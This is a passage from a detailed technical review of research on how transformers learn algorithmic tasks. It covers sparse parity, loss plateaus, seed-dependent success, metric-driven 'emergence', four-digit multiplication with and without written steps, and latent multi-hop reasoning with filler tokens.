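| 32 | 4,960 | 601 million | Almost never learned within 10,000 steps, except with 1 or all 32 cells |

The success with all 32 cells is less impressive because every output bit is then the same, so a network that fails to compute the parity can still copy its first output bit 31 times. The failures at 32 cells also depend on the number of training steps. Barak and colleagues' networks learned parities of three bits out of 30, but they trained for up to 100,000 steps and had only one parity to learn.

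Baherwani and colleagues then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct cells, and the networks learned smoothly and almost at once. With subsets of 8 cells out of 16, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while training with the bonus converged in under 1,000. Most of the training time therefore goes into finding the correct cells, and computing their parity is quick once the network reads them. But the bonus is an extra component, so its success does not prove that a network without it could represent the same solution.

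A second task separates the length of the context from the difficulty of the pattern. Each cell in a row depends on only three neighbouring cells in the row before, so the pattern is equally simple at any row length. The network must infer which of 256 rules applies from the earlier rows. Networks learned the task for rows of up to 256 cells, with longer plateaus for longer rows, but made no progress in 10,000 steps on rows of 512. With a bonus for the correct cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length.

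More attention heads made both tasks easier, perhaps because each head is a separate chance to find the solution. More layers made the parity task harder. Networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps, although a one-layer network learns it reliably. A deep transformer could in principle leave the extra layers idle, so training probably failed to find a solution that exists. MLP-Mixer, which learns a fixed mixing of positions instead of computing attention, solved the parity task about ten times faster than the transformer but did worse on the neighbouring-cells task.

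Changing the data can also help. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences, either nested brackets or evolving rows of cells, before switching to text. With either kind, the models learned to complete a repeated word earlier than models trained on text alone, even counting the extra training. The numbered-list skill did not consistently benefit, and none of the models passed the string-copying test within 5,000 steps. These results are tentative because there were only four seeds and the runs differed so much.

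### What happens inside a plateau

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines whether anything useful happens during a long plateau, using small transformers trained on fresh examples at every step. The main task is a moving sum, in which the network copies the first of 16 numbers, then adds each neighbouring pair mod 17. For an input that starts 3, 7, 15, the output starts 3, 10, 5.

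The network learned to copy the first number quickly. On the rest it stalled, and several things happened during the stall:

- **Repeated outputs.** Within about 50 steps, around 80% of the output tokens were identical to the next one, although random starting weights produce few repeats.
- **Collapsed representations.** The lists of numbers that the network computes for different positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. The network was treating different positions as nearly the same.
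- **Improving attention.** The share of attention on the correct inputs rose steadily, including between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly fell.

The third change is hidden progress like that seen in sparse parity. Gopalani and Hu tested whether this progress controls the length of the plateau. Multiplying the attention on the correct inputs by 10 from the first step shortened the plateau and reduced the repetition, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both.

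In another test, they took the attention weights and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token and position) from a finished run, froze them and trained the remaining layers from a random start. These networks learned much faster and without a noticeable plateau. Starting with the finished embeddings alone, or with the finished layers that process each position after attention, did not have this effect. The reused weights come from a network with the same architecture, so a network that stalls can certainly represent the solution.

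Other algorithmic tasks also had partial solutions. When adding two four-digit numbers, the network learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1, before the others. The multiplication networks in the next section stall without having learned the middle digits. Repetition seems easy to learn, since the loss had no noticeable plateau when the correct output was the first input number repeated.

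Gopalani and Hu saw similar signs early in the training of large language models. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between positions rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps, and many outputs were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The interventions used only small models, so it is untested whether slow attention learning causes this collapse in large ones. Gopalani and Hu also leave open why attention learning is so slow.

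### Success as a probability

Ten seeds are enough to show that runs differ, but too few to measure how the chance of success changes with size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition with 200 seeds at each size. The networks wrote their answers starting from the last digit and had markers to help them line up the digits. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

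At many sizes, the runs split into those that solved many of the longer sums and those that solved almost none. As size increased, the most common result stayed near failure and then jumped. The share of runs that solved more than 20% of the test sums rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where more than a few runs first succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret such points as the minimum capacity for the skill. These points are well below the size at which most runs succeed.

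Training only one model at each size would hide this variation between runs. Suppose the success rates at four increasing sizes are 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. With one model per size, there is a 71% chance that the models fail up to some size and succeed at every larger one, which would look like a sudden jump. The size at which the jump occurs would vary from one series of models to the next. In another 25% of series, the skill would appear at one size and be missing at a larger one.

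A larger network is not always more likely to succeed. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to count from one number to another, using 250 seeds per size, then tested them on sequences twice as long as any in training. Over part of the range of widths, wider networks succeeded less often, although the successful ones kept improving with width.

Because the test sums are longer than any in training, solving them does not directly lower the training loss. A run can fit every training length perfectly and still fail at 40 digits. On the counting task, all the one-layer networks were nearly perfect at the trained lengths, but none succeeded at the longer ones. These experiments resemble modular addition, where several solutions fit the training data. They show how the outcome varies with the seed, but a failed run has not necessarily missed a setting with a lower training loss.

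The same applies to an experiment on English grammar. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, either moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. Only the second rule is correct in English. The models were then tested on new sentences for which the two rules produce different questions. Most of the 80 six-layer models followed the correct rule on nearly all of these sentences, while some followed the wrong rule just as consistently. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, without applying either rule reliably.

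### Relearning a multiple-choice test

The training loss rewards the skill more directly in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Training many large models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, they tried 80 sets of random weights for each mixture.

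| Share of MMLU questions in training | Results on new MMLU questions |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All runs around 25% or above |

Guessing among four answers would score 25%. The runs near zero scored lower because they had not learned to answer in the required format. The better group had learned the format, and some of those runs had also recovered part of the model's earlier knowledge. At the 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or above.

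This case meets the conditions of the three-step argument better than addition does. The network answered these questions well with its original weights, so a good setting exists for it. The training data contain questions in the same format, so learning that format lowers the loss. Yet some runs did not learn it in two passes through the data, though runs with either more questions or a larger model learned it consistently. The experiment is weaker evidence about finding new knowledge, because most of the network was already trained and the groups differ mostly in format.

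### Whether sudden abilities come from the metric

Zhao and colleagues relate their results to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are emergent, meaning that they are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly at a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps appear only because of the metric chosen.

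An exact-match score can create a jump in this way. Suppose an answer has 40 digits, the score counts only answers with every digit correct, and errors are independent:

| Accuracy on each digit | Share of answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 12.9% |
| 99% | 66.9% |

Accuracy on single digits improves steadily, while the score for whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. In such a case, a continuous measure such as the loss would show progress well before the jump.

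Baherwani and colleagues answer that the probability of the correct token, which is continuous, also jumps during training. But probability can hide gradual progress too. When it rises from 0.1% to 10%, it still looks low on a plot, but the loss on that token has fallen by two-thirds, from 6.9 to 2.3.

Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence because they measured the loss itself. For addition, they took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test sums. The runs split into two groups on this measure at the same sizes as they had on accuracy. On MMLU, the runs formed more than one cluster on the loss at the 10% mixture, and the probability that a single cluster would look so divided was below 0.001. Weak runs with similar accuracy also fell into separate groups on the loss. On the counting task, though, the failed runs were more spread out on the loss than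 on accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis did not explain every jump. According to Zhao and colleagues, 8% of the tasks with the most sudden improvements in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, still showed abrupt improvements under continuous metrics. A jump in a score can therefore come from the metric, from a real change within one run, or from comparing runs that happened to fall into different groups. Distinguishing these causes requires a continuous metric and several seeds at each model size.

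### A smooth loss made of sudden gains

The total loss of language models falls smoothly and predictably with size and data, even if individual skills arrive abruptly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation called the quantization model, which Baherwani and colleagues adopt. In this model, a network learns many separate skills suddenly, but each skill affects only a small part of the text. The resulting small drops in loss happen at different times, so their sum looks smooth, as it does for the mixture of sparse parities in an earlier section.

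If skills are numbered from most to least common, and learning skill k lowers the average loss by 1/k², then the loss left to remove after the first n skills is about 1/n. It halves each time the number of learned skills doubles, so the loss curve is smooth and predictable even though each skill is either fully present or fully absent.

Suppose one run learns the first 100 skills except number 50. Its total loss is about the same as that of a run that has learned only the first 96, because the rarer skills 97 to 100 together lower the loss about as much as skill 50 would. A falling total loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a run has learned a particular skill, even a fairly common one.

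The bump that Olsson and colleagues found is an exception because copying helps with so much text that learning it visibly changes the total loss. They note that the effect of learning a skill such as arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve. The Qwen2.5 experiments are more typical. The 80 runs' losses on their training mixture formed a single smooth cluster, while their losses on MMLU questions split into separate groups.

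## Four-digit multiplication: a solution that exists but plain training misses

A small transformer can learn to multiply two four-digit numbers perfectly, but the same transformer fails when it trains only on questions and answers. The failed network also gets nearly all of its training examples wrong, so finding the solution would have lowered its training loss. Multiplication is therefore a stricter test of the three-step argument than modular addition, where a memorising solution fits the training data as well as a general one.

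### Why the middle digits are hard

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds the products up in columns. Number the digits from the right, so that the factors are a₃a₂a₁a₀ and b₃b₂b₁b₀. Column k contains the products aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k. Adding the carry from the column to its right gives a running total. The last digit of the running total goes into the answer, and the rest is the carry for the next column. For 4827 × 3659:

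| Column | Products | Sum | Carry in | Running total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7·9 | 63 | 0 | 63 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 7·5 + 2·9 | 53 | 6 | 59 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 7·6 + 2·5 + 8·9 | 124 | 5 | 129 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 7·3 + 2·6 + 8·5 + 4·9 | 109 | 12 | 121 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 2·3 + 8·6 + 4·5 | 74 | 12 | 86 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 8·3 + 4·6 | 48 | 8 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 4·3 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
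| 7 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 17,661,993. Its outer digits are fairly easy to find because the units digit depends on one product, and a rough estimate of the answer's size gives the first digit. The digit in column 3 depends on all eight input digits, through four products in that column and six more that affect the carry into it.

A partly correct calculation also reveals little about a middle digit, because the digit is only the remainder after dividing by 10. Suppose the input digits are random, the carry into column 3 is given, and a network has worked out some of the four products. Its best guess is that the missing products add up to a multiple of 10:

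| Products worked out | Chance of the right digit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% |
| 1 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 14.5% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 100% |

Blind guessing scores 10%. As with parities and long compositions, most of the improvement comes when the last part of the solution is in place, although here each earlier part helps slightly.

In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with a one-layer transformer on five-digit numbers. The model got the units digit right every time and the first digit 91% of the time, but scored between 9.5% and 13.4% on the six middle digits. They also tested second factors such as 30007, whose two nonzero digits produce partial results that overlap in only two columns. Accuracy was 29% and 40% in those columns and at least 85% in all the others. The main obstacle is therefore adding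 up the products in a column rather than multiplying single digits.

Writing the products down does not remove this obstacle. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes tiny transformers that write out every partial product before answering. For 983 × 43, one network correctly wrote 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required adding as many as nine such terms in a single step, and accuracy on multi-digit multiplication was 0%.

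### Removing the written steps gradually

A language model that writes intermediate results before its answer is using a chain of thought. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used such steps as temporary help. For 12 × 34, the network first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. They then delete the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, and keep training the network until it has to give 408 immediately. Huang and colleagues' proof for parity, described earlier, uses the same idea.

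Deng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 12 layers, using 808,000 examples for each length:

| Digits in each factor | Questions and answers only | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

The method needs careful tuning. On seven-digit numbers, removing 8 tokens per epoch (one pass through the training data) worked, but removing 16 did not. Deleting the steps from the right instead of the left worked much less well. On nine-digit numbers, Deng and colleagues show two runs that differ only in their random seed, and only one solved the task. So the extra supervision makes a solution reachable but doesn't guarantee that every run will reach it.

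An older method trains the network to imitate the internal states of a second network that writes out its steps. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), this raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 2% to 96%.

Showing the steps in only some examples helps less. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports training GPT-2 models from random weights on 808,000 multiplication examples. When few examples contained written steps, accuracy stayed close to 0% throughout this training. Models began to succeed when about half the examples contained steps, and the successful models wrote out their steps before answering.

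### Success and failure in one architecture

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the smallest transformer in which gradual removal works. It had two layers with four attention heads each. They trained it from random weights on 80,800 four-digit examples, with all digits written from right to left, and compared it with networks that never saw any steps:

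| Training | Layers | Whole answers correct | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps gradually removed | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Questions and answers only | 2 | about 1% | 81% |
| Questions and answers only | 12 | about 1% | 80% |

The successful network converged in 13 epochs. The plain two-layer run had levelled off by then and was no better after 60.

Once the steps are gone, the successful network receives the same input as the plain one and must produce the same output. Its weights would therefore also work in the plain network, which has the same architecture. The plain network scored only about 1% on its training examples too, so those weights would have greatly reduced its loss.

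Once the network has the solution, it also keeps it under plain training. The written steps take up roughly 45 tokens, and Bai and colleagues removed eight per epoch, so no steps were left after about six of the 13 epochs. The network trained on only questions and answers for the remaining epochs and finished with perfect accuracy. Since the plain loss does not push the network away from the solution, the difficulty must lie in reaching it from random weights.

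### How the successful network multiplies

The first layer of the successful network forms products, and the second layer collects the ones it needs. As the network processes the question, each first-layer head reads one digit from each factor and stores the combined result at the current position, where later positions can retrieve it.

The output digit in column 2, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁, a₀b₂ and a carry. At the position of b₂, one head attends to a₁ and b₁ while another attends to a₀ and b₂. Other positions store a₂b₀ and the products that determine the carry. When the network predicts the digit, its second-layer heads attend to only these positions. The connections form a tree with the input digits as the leaves and the output digit as the root.

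Each head adds weighted representations of its two digits, so different pairs generally give different sums. The network represents the digits as corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at one end and the odd digits at the other. This arrangement comes from sine and cosine waves like those in the modular addition networks. Bai and colleagues found no obvious pattern of this kind in the network that failed.

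Replacing one input digit at random changed the successful network's output digits in the way long multiplication requires. In the failed network, many of the effects of early input digits on middle output digits were missing. A linear formula also predicted the running totals much more accurately from the successful network's internal state than from the failed one's.

### Where plain training stops

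Bai and colleagues tracked the loss and the gradient for each output digit separately. In the plain run, the model learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one almost immediately, and the digit in column 2 later. The losses for columns 3 to 6 levelled off and stayed high, even though these digits were by then the only source of gradient. The 12-layer network showed the same pattern.

However, the network did better than chance on the four middle digits. If it had guessed those at random and got the other four right every time, its digit accuracy would have been 55%, well below the 81% it reached. Its estimate of the answer's size probably narrows down the higher of the middle digits.

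### Using the running total as an extra target

To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues trained the two-layer network without any written steps but added an auxiliary loss. At each output digit, a linear readout from two second-layer heads had to predict that column's running total. The full loss was

answer loss + λ · average of (predicted total − true total)²,

where λ sets the weight of the extra target. In the example above, the target for column 3 is 121, while the answer itself shows only the final 1. With this addition, the network reached 99% accuracy.

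The running total is easier to learn step by step than its last digit. If a column is the sum of four products of random digits, computing one product removes a quarter of the sum's variance but raises the chance of guessing the last digit correctly only from 10.7% to 11.6%. Adding the running total as a target therefore gives each product a useful gradient of its own, much as separate targets removed the plateau in the opening section's product of weights.

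The network learned the outer digits first, then worked inwards to column 5. Its attention again formed a tree, although one head also read all the digits needed for a column at once. The readout plays no part in producing the answer, so the finished network is a second solution in the architecture where plain training failed.

### Outer digits first

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which transformers learn the digits of simpler sums and products. When a network learned to add four numbers of up to three digits, it learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even if it had to write the units digit first. When it learned to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, it learned the digits of the answer from both ends inwards.

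They explain the order by how well each input digit predicts the digits of the answer. When numbers are added, their hundreds digits are correlated with the thousands digit of the sum, because larger numbers have larger sums. But no single input digit helps predict a lower digit of the sum. If the hundreds column adds up to 7, 17 or 27, the hundreds digit of the answer is 7. Once the network has the carry, it can distinguish these cases. A carry of 2 means that the total was 27, which makes large input digits more likely. Learning one digit therefore makes it possible to learn the next.

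To test this, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues trained the network on correct answers but ignored its errors on the thousands digit. After 800,000 steps, it still got the other three digits wrong about 90% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The same architecture exceeds 97% accuracy when errors on every digit count, so it can represent the lower digits. In long addition, the lower digits do not depend on the thousands digit, yet the network learned them only when it was also trained on the thousands digit.

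This also helps explain why Bai and colleagues' auxiliary loss works. A column's digit and its carry together make up the running total, so the extra target provides information that a plain network has to infer from neighbouring digits.

### A space between the digits

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, report that changing the format can be enough for training to find a solution. They trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters on four-digit multiplication, without written intermediate steps. With a space token between the digits, three seeds reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy on whole answers. Without spaces, a single run reached 1%.

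They suggest that the spaces separate the job of representing one digit from that of computing the next. The network predicts each token from the position before it, so without spaces it must do both jobs at the same position. A space represents no digit, so the network can use that position entirely to compute the next digit and its carry.

Measurements of the trained networks support part of this explanation. The internal state at the space before a digit encodes the carry as an angle on a ring. For one middle column, Satariyan and colleagues replaced this state with the state from another example that had a different carry but nearly always the same column sum. In 84% of cases, the network then wrote the digit that the other carry required. Most of the remaining errors were off by one and fell in the two middle columns, which the network had learned last.

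These results cannot be compared directly with Bai and colleagues' 1%, because Satariyan and colleagues used a larger network and a million examples, included shorter numbers padded with zeros, and wrote answers from left to right. They also chose the examples so that answers with few carries and with many were both well represented.

Satariyan and colleagues did only one run without spaces, which limits their evidence for the effect of spaces. That run lasted 200,000 steps, twice as long as the others, and its middle digits never converged, but other seeds might have succeeded. Spaces also give the network more positions in which to compute, so success with them does not prove that the same solution exists without them. Satariyan and colleagues propose testing other filler tokens, and putting spaces only in the question or only in the answer.

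### Digit order, padding and easy examples

Some networks have learned four-digit multiplication completely from questions and answers. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small from random weights on 300,000 examples. The factors had between one and five digits, with each length equally common. Accuracy on two four-digit factors depended strongly on the format:

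| Format | Accuracy on four-digit factors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% |
| Answer written from right to left | 28% |
| All numbers padded with zeros to a fixed length | 73% |
| Both changes | 100% |

Padding keeps each digit in the same place however long the number is, so a rule the network learns on short numbers also applies to long ones. Writing the answer from right to left lets the network begin with the digit that needs the fewest products.

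The format was not enough without easy examples. Shen and colleagues trained further networks on factors of up to ten digits, with both changes, and varied only how often a factor had a single digit:

| Share of factors with one digit | Four-digit factors | Seven-digit factors |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 100% | 0% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying by a single digit produces one row of a long multiplication, so the network can learn to compute a row before it has to add several together. These examples play the same role as the short terms in a staircase target. Since the architecture and format were the same in every run, the successful runs show that parameters that multiply four-digit numbers well also existed for the network that scored 0%.

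Depth can also matter. For five-digit multiplication without written steps, Qiu and colleagues report 0% accuracy with one layer, whether the answer was written left to right or right to left. A deeper network reached 79.1% left to right and 99.9% right to left. The one-layer network may have failed because it lacked capacity, but the deeper network's success is hard to reconcile with any general claim that transformers cannot learn multiplication from answers.

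### Laying the calculation out on a grid

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that the long-distance connections come from writing numbers in a line and are not part of multiplication. Wei's network works on a two-dimensional grid in which each cell already contains the product of one binary digit from each factor. At every step, the products move diagonally towards the first column, where they are added and their carries passed on. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the products add up to 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, from the lowest binary place to the highest. Carrying then gives 100011, which is 35.

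Each cell's update depends only on that cell and its eight neighbours, and all cells follow the same rule. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six binary digits. The network, applied repeatedly, multiplied every tested pair correctly, including numbers with 4,096 binary digits.

However, this network was trained on every intermediate step, so it did not have to discover the method from answers. Each training example showed the grid at some stage of a correct calculation, and the target was the grid one step later. The layout also included the results of the single-digit multiplications from the start. Wei's result shows that the right representation can make multiplication local and easy to learn with step-by-step labels, but it does not show whether final answers alone would be enough. It also covers only binary numbers, whose carries are simpler than decimal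 ones.

Wei's tests with smaller networks provide another case of runs missing a solution that exists:

| Parameters | Successful seeds out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 81 | 3 |
| 161 | 9 |
| 321 | 10 |
| 641 | 10 |

Three runs succeeded, so 81 parameters can be enough, but most runs of that size did not find a rule that worked on longer numbers. Transformers given the same grid learned to predict single steps perfectly, but failed on larger grids when they had to apply their own predictions repeatedly. They failed because they became unstable outside the training sizes, which is little evidence about whether they missed a lower training loss.

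### A local minimum or a long plateau

Bai and colleagues conclude that plain training gets stuck in a local optimum that lacks the necessary long-range connections. Their measurements clearly show that the connections are missing, but do not establish that the network is at a local minimum.

The loss stayed flat from about epoch 13 to epoch 60, so training could have been at a local minimum or on a plateau near a saddle point. The remaining gradient on the middle digits does not show which, because even at a local minimum the gradients from separate digits can be nonzero and cancel out, and small batches add noise.

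The training budget was small compared with those of some successful experiments. Sixty epochs of 80,800 examples amount to 4.8 million presentations, while Satariyan and colleagues' networks with spaces had 12.8 million and Shen and colleagues' networks had 90 million. But Qiu and colleagues describe a standard run of 5,000 steps with 64 examples each, or 320,000 presentations. If their deeper networks kept to this budget, too little training cannot be the whole explanation. The experiments also differ in network size, data and format, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one factor.

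Bai and colleagues cite MathGLM, an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95% on four-digit multiplication, as evidence that scale does not solve the problem. But a network that mostly guessed the middle digits could not get 95% of whole answers right, so that model did not have the failure they describe. Deng and colleagues list MathGLM's accuracy without written steps at three sizes. It was 80% with 100 million parameters, 90% with 500 million and 95% with 2 billion. They attribute this success to a large training set that included both shorter and longer numbers.

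The 95% result is therefore evidence against the claim that transformers cannot learn multiplication from answers. It is still consistent with the narrower finding that a two-layer network, trained for 60 epochs on 80,800 four-digit examples, did not learn a solution that it could represent.

Several experiments on that two-layer network would help to establish why it failed:

- **Many more seeds.** Bai and colleagues report no success rate across seeds. Even 20 failures in 20 runs would be compatible with a success rate of 14%, since that outcome would still occur about 5% of the time.
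- **Much longer runs.** Matching Shen and colleagues' 90 million presentations would take about 1,100 epochs. A late drop in the loss would prove that the network had been on a plateau, but a loss that stayed flat would not prove that it was at a minimum.
- **Measurements of the slope and curvature.** Researchers could compute the gradient over all the training examples at the stuck weights. If it is close to zero, the curvature there would distinguish a saddle point from a minimum.
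- **Plain training from damaged solutions.** Adding increasing amounts of random noise to the successful weights, then training on questions and answers alone, would measure how close to the solution a plain run has to start.
- **Temporary help.** If the running-total target is needed only for the first few epochs, the obstacle lies near the start, and plain training can complete the rest of the route.
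- **One change of data or format at a time.** Adding spaces, or replacing a few per cent of the factors with single digits, would show whether either change is enough in the network that failed.

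## Multi-step reasoning without written steps

Answering the question "Where was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" takes two steps. A language model that first writes "Mary Shelley" can then find her birthplace, London. If it has to answer immediately, it must find the author and then the birthplace in a single pass through its layers. Researchers call a question like this a two-hop question and the author the bridge entity.

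In early experiments on this kind of hidden reasoning, small networks learned to use extra computation before an answer only with special training data, and the commercial models of 2023 did not benefit from it at all. Several larger models have since learned to use it, apparently without training aimed at it.

### Two lookups in the right order

A transformer processes each position in the text through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below have computed. To answer where a book's author was born, the model must therefore identify the author in a lower layer than the one where it looks up her birthplace. Suppose a model identifies Mary Shelley in layer 30 but looks up birthplaces in layers 10 to 20. It stores both facts but cannot combine them in one pass. Writing the name down solves the problem, because the name then enters the network again at the first layer.

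*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Eden Biran and colleagues found signs of this problem in existing models. They located the bridge entity in early layers and the second lookup in later ones. Copying a later layer's state into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also describes evidence that higher layers often don't use the bridge entity after the model has retrieved it correctly.

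A correct answer to a two-step question does not prove that a model looked up both facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because her name often appears near those words. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

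*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, which rule out this shortcut. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This suggests that a network's ability to chain facts depends on how it learned them as well as on its architecture.

### Data for two, three and four steps

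In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training a network needs to reason in several steps without writing them down. They invented 500 people in five levels of 100. Everyone below the top level has 20 relations, such as instructor or teacher, and each relation leads to a random person one level up. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 Small from random weights on all the individual facts and some chained questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", then tested them on chained questions that were not in the training data.

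| Steps | Possible questions | Smallest tested amount that worked | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

On four-step questions, the networks' average accuracy rose abruptly from 6.3% with a million training questions to 100% with two million. The networks that failed had the same architecture as those that succeeded, so they could have represented the same solution. But they may have memorised their training questions, as networks can in modular addition, so their failure doesn't necessarily mean that gradient descent missed a setting with lower training loss.

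The network needs more training data when there are more possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, four-step questions had 400 combinations, as many as ordinary two-step questions. The network then learned the four-step questions from 20,000 examples.

The order of training also mattered. Starting with two-step questions and adding longer ones in stages cut the number of four-step questions needed from two million to 100,000, not counting the easier questions. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less, although it is enough in the theory of composed permutations described earlier. Yao and colleagues found that staged training first builds the early lookups and then adds the later ones on top.

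In a network that had learned four-step questions, all the intermediate people could be read from the internal state just before the answer. Replacing that state with one from a question with a different first person in the chain had the strongest effect in the first layer. Replacements that changed the second person mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and those that changed later people mattered mainly in higher layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether large pretrained models follow this order.

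Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers must grow with the number of steps, for some sets of relations and if the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question:

layers ≥ steps / (8 · precision in bits · width · attention heads).

For a network with 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem does not require a second layer for any chain shorter than that. The evidence that a four-step question needs several layers comes from the experiments.

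General text may provide too little practice even for two-step reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The test prompt gives the birth years of three people, pairs each with a new person born in the same year, and asks when one of the new people was born. Guessing scores 33.3%, and no model reliably did better. The prompt contains every fact needed, so missing knowledge cannot explain the failure. Two lookups in the text are enough to find the answer, so a network of this size can probably represent the solution.

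### What meaningless tokens can add

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, are placed between a question and its answer and carry no information about the problem. Each one gives the network another position at which to compute, where it can read the question, store a result and pass it on to later positions.

A model asked to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon could look up 74 at one dot and 6 at another, then add them. Both lookups can happen in the same layers because neither depends on the other's result.

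In the *Frankenstein* example, the second lookup still depends on the result of the first. Filler adds positions but no layers, so every path from the question to the answer still passes through the same number of layers. But extra positions can sometimes replace depth. In principle, a network could look up the birthplaces of several likely authors at once, then select the correct birthplace when it has identified the author.

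*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a way to calculate the depth limit for a given network. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that the network can do without interpretable intermediate steps, and it reports upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. These bounds describe what the architecture permits, and a trained model may use much less of that depth.

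### The negative result of 2024

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether a small transformer could learn to use filler. The network received a list of numbers and had to decide whether any three add up to zero, adding each digit position separately and dropping the carries. For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 73 + 27 gives 90 and adding 10 gives 00.

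A network can solve this in parallel. One layer computes the sum of a different pair at each dot, the next layer checks whether a third number completes any of the pairs, and the final position checks whether there was a match at any dot.

A four-layer network with 34 million parameters trained on ten million examples, half of which included the written pair sums and half of which had dots in their place. On lists of 12 numbers, the network then reached 100% accuracy with only dots before the answer. Networks trained to answer immediately scored 66%, close to chance, despite training for five times as many steps. On lists of six numbers, both kinds of network learned the task.

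The network computed useful results at the dots. Pfau and colleagues took a network trained on lists of 14 numbers, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when 60% of them were available.

However, networks that trained only on sequences with dots stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 numbers, for all three seeds. This was no better than answering immediately. The mixed training had found good weights for the same architecture and the same task, so this is a clear case of a solution that exists and that gradient descent did not reach. Pfau and colleagues gave two reasons:

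- **The dots have no targets of their own.** A written pair sum tells the network what to compute at that position. With dots, the network has to work this out from the final answer alone.
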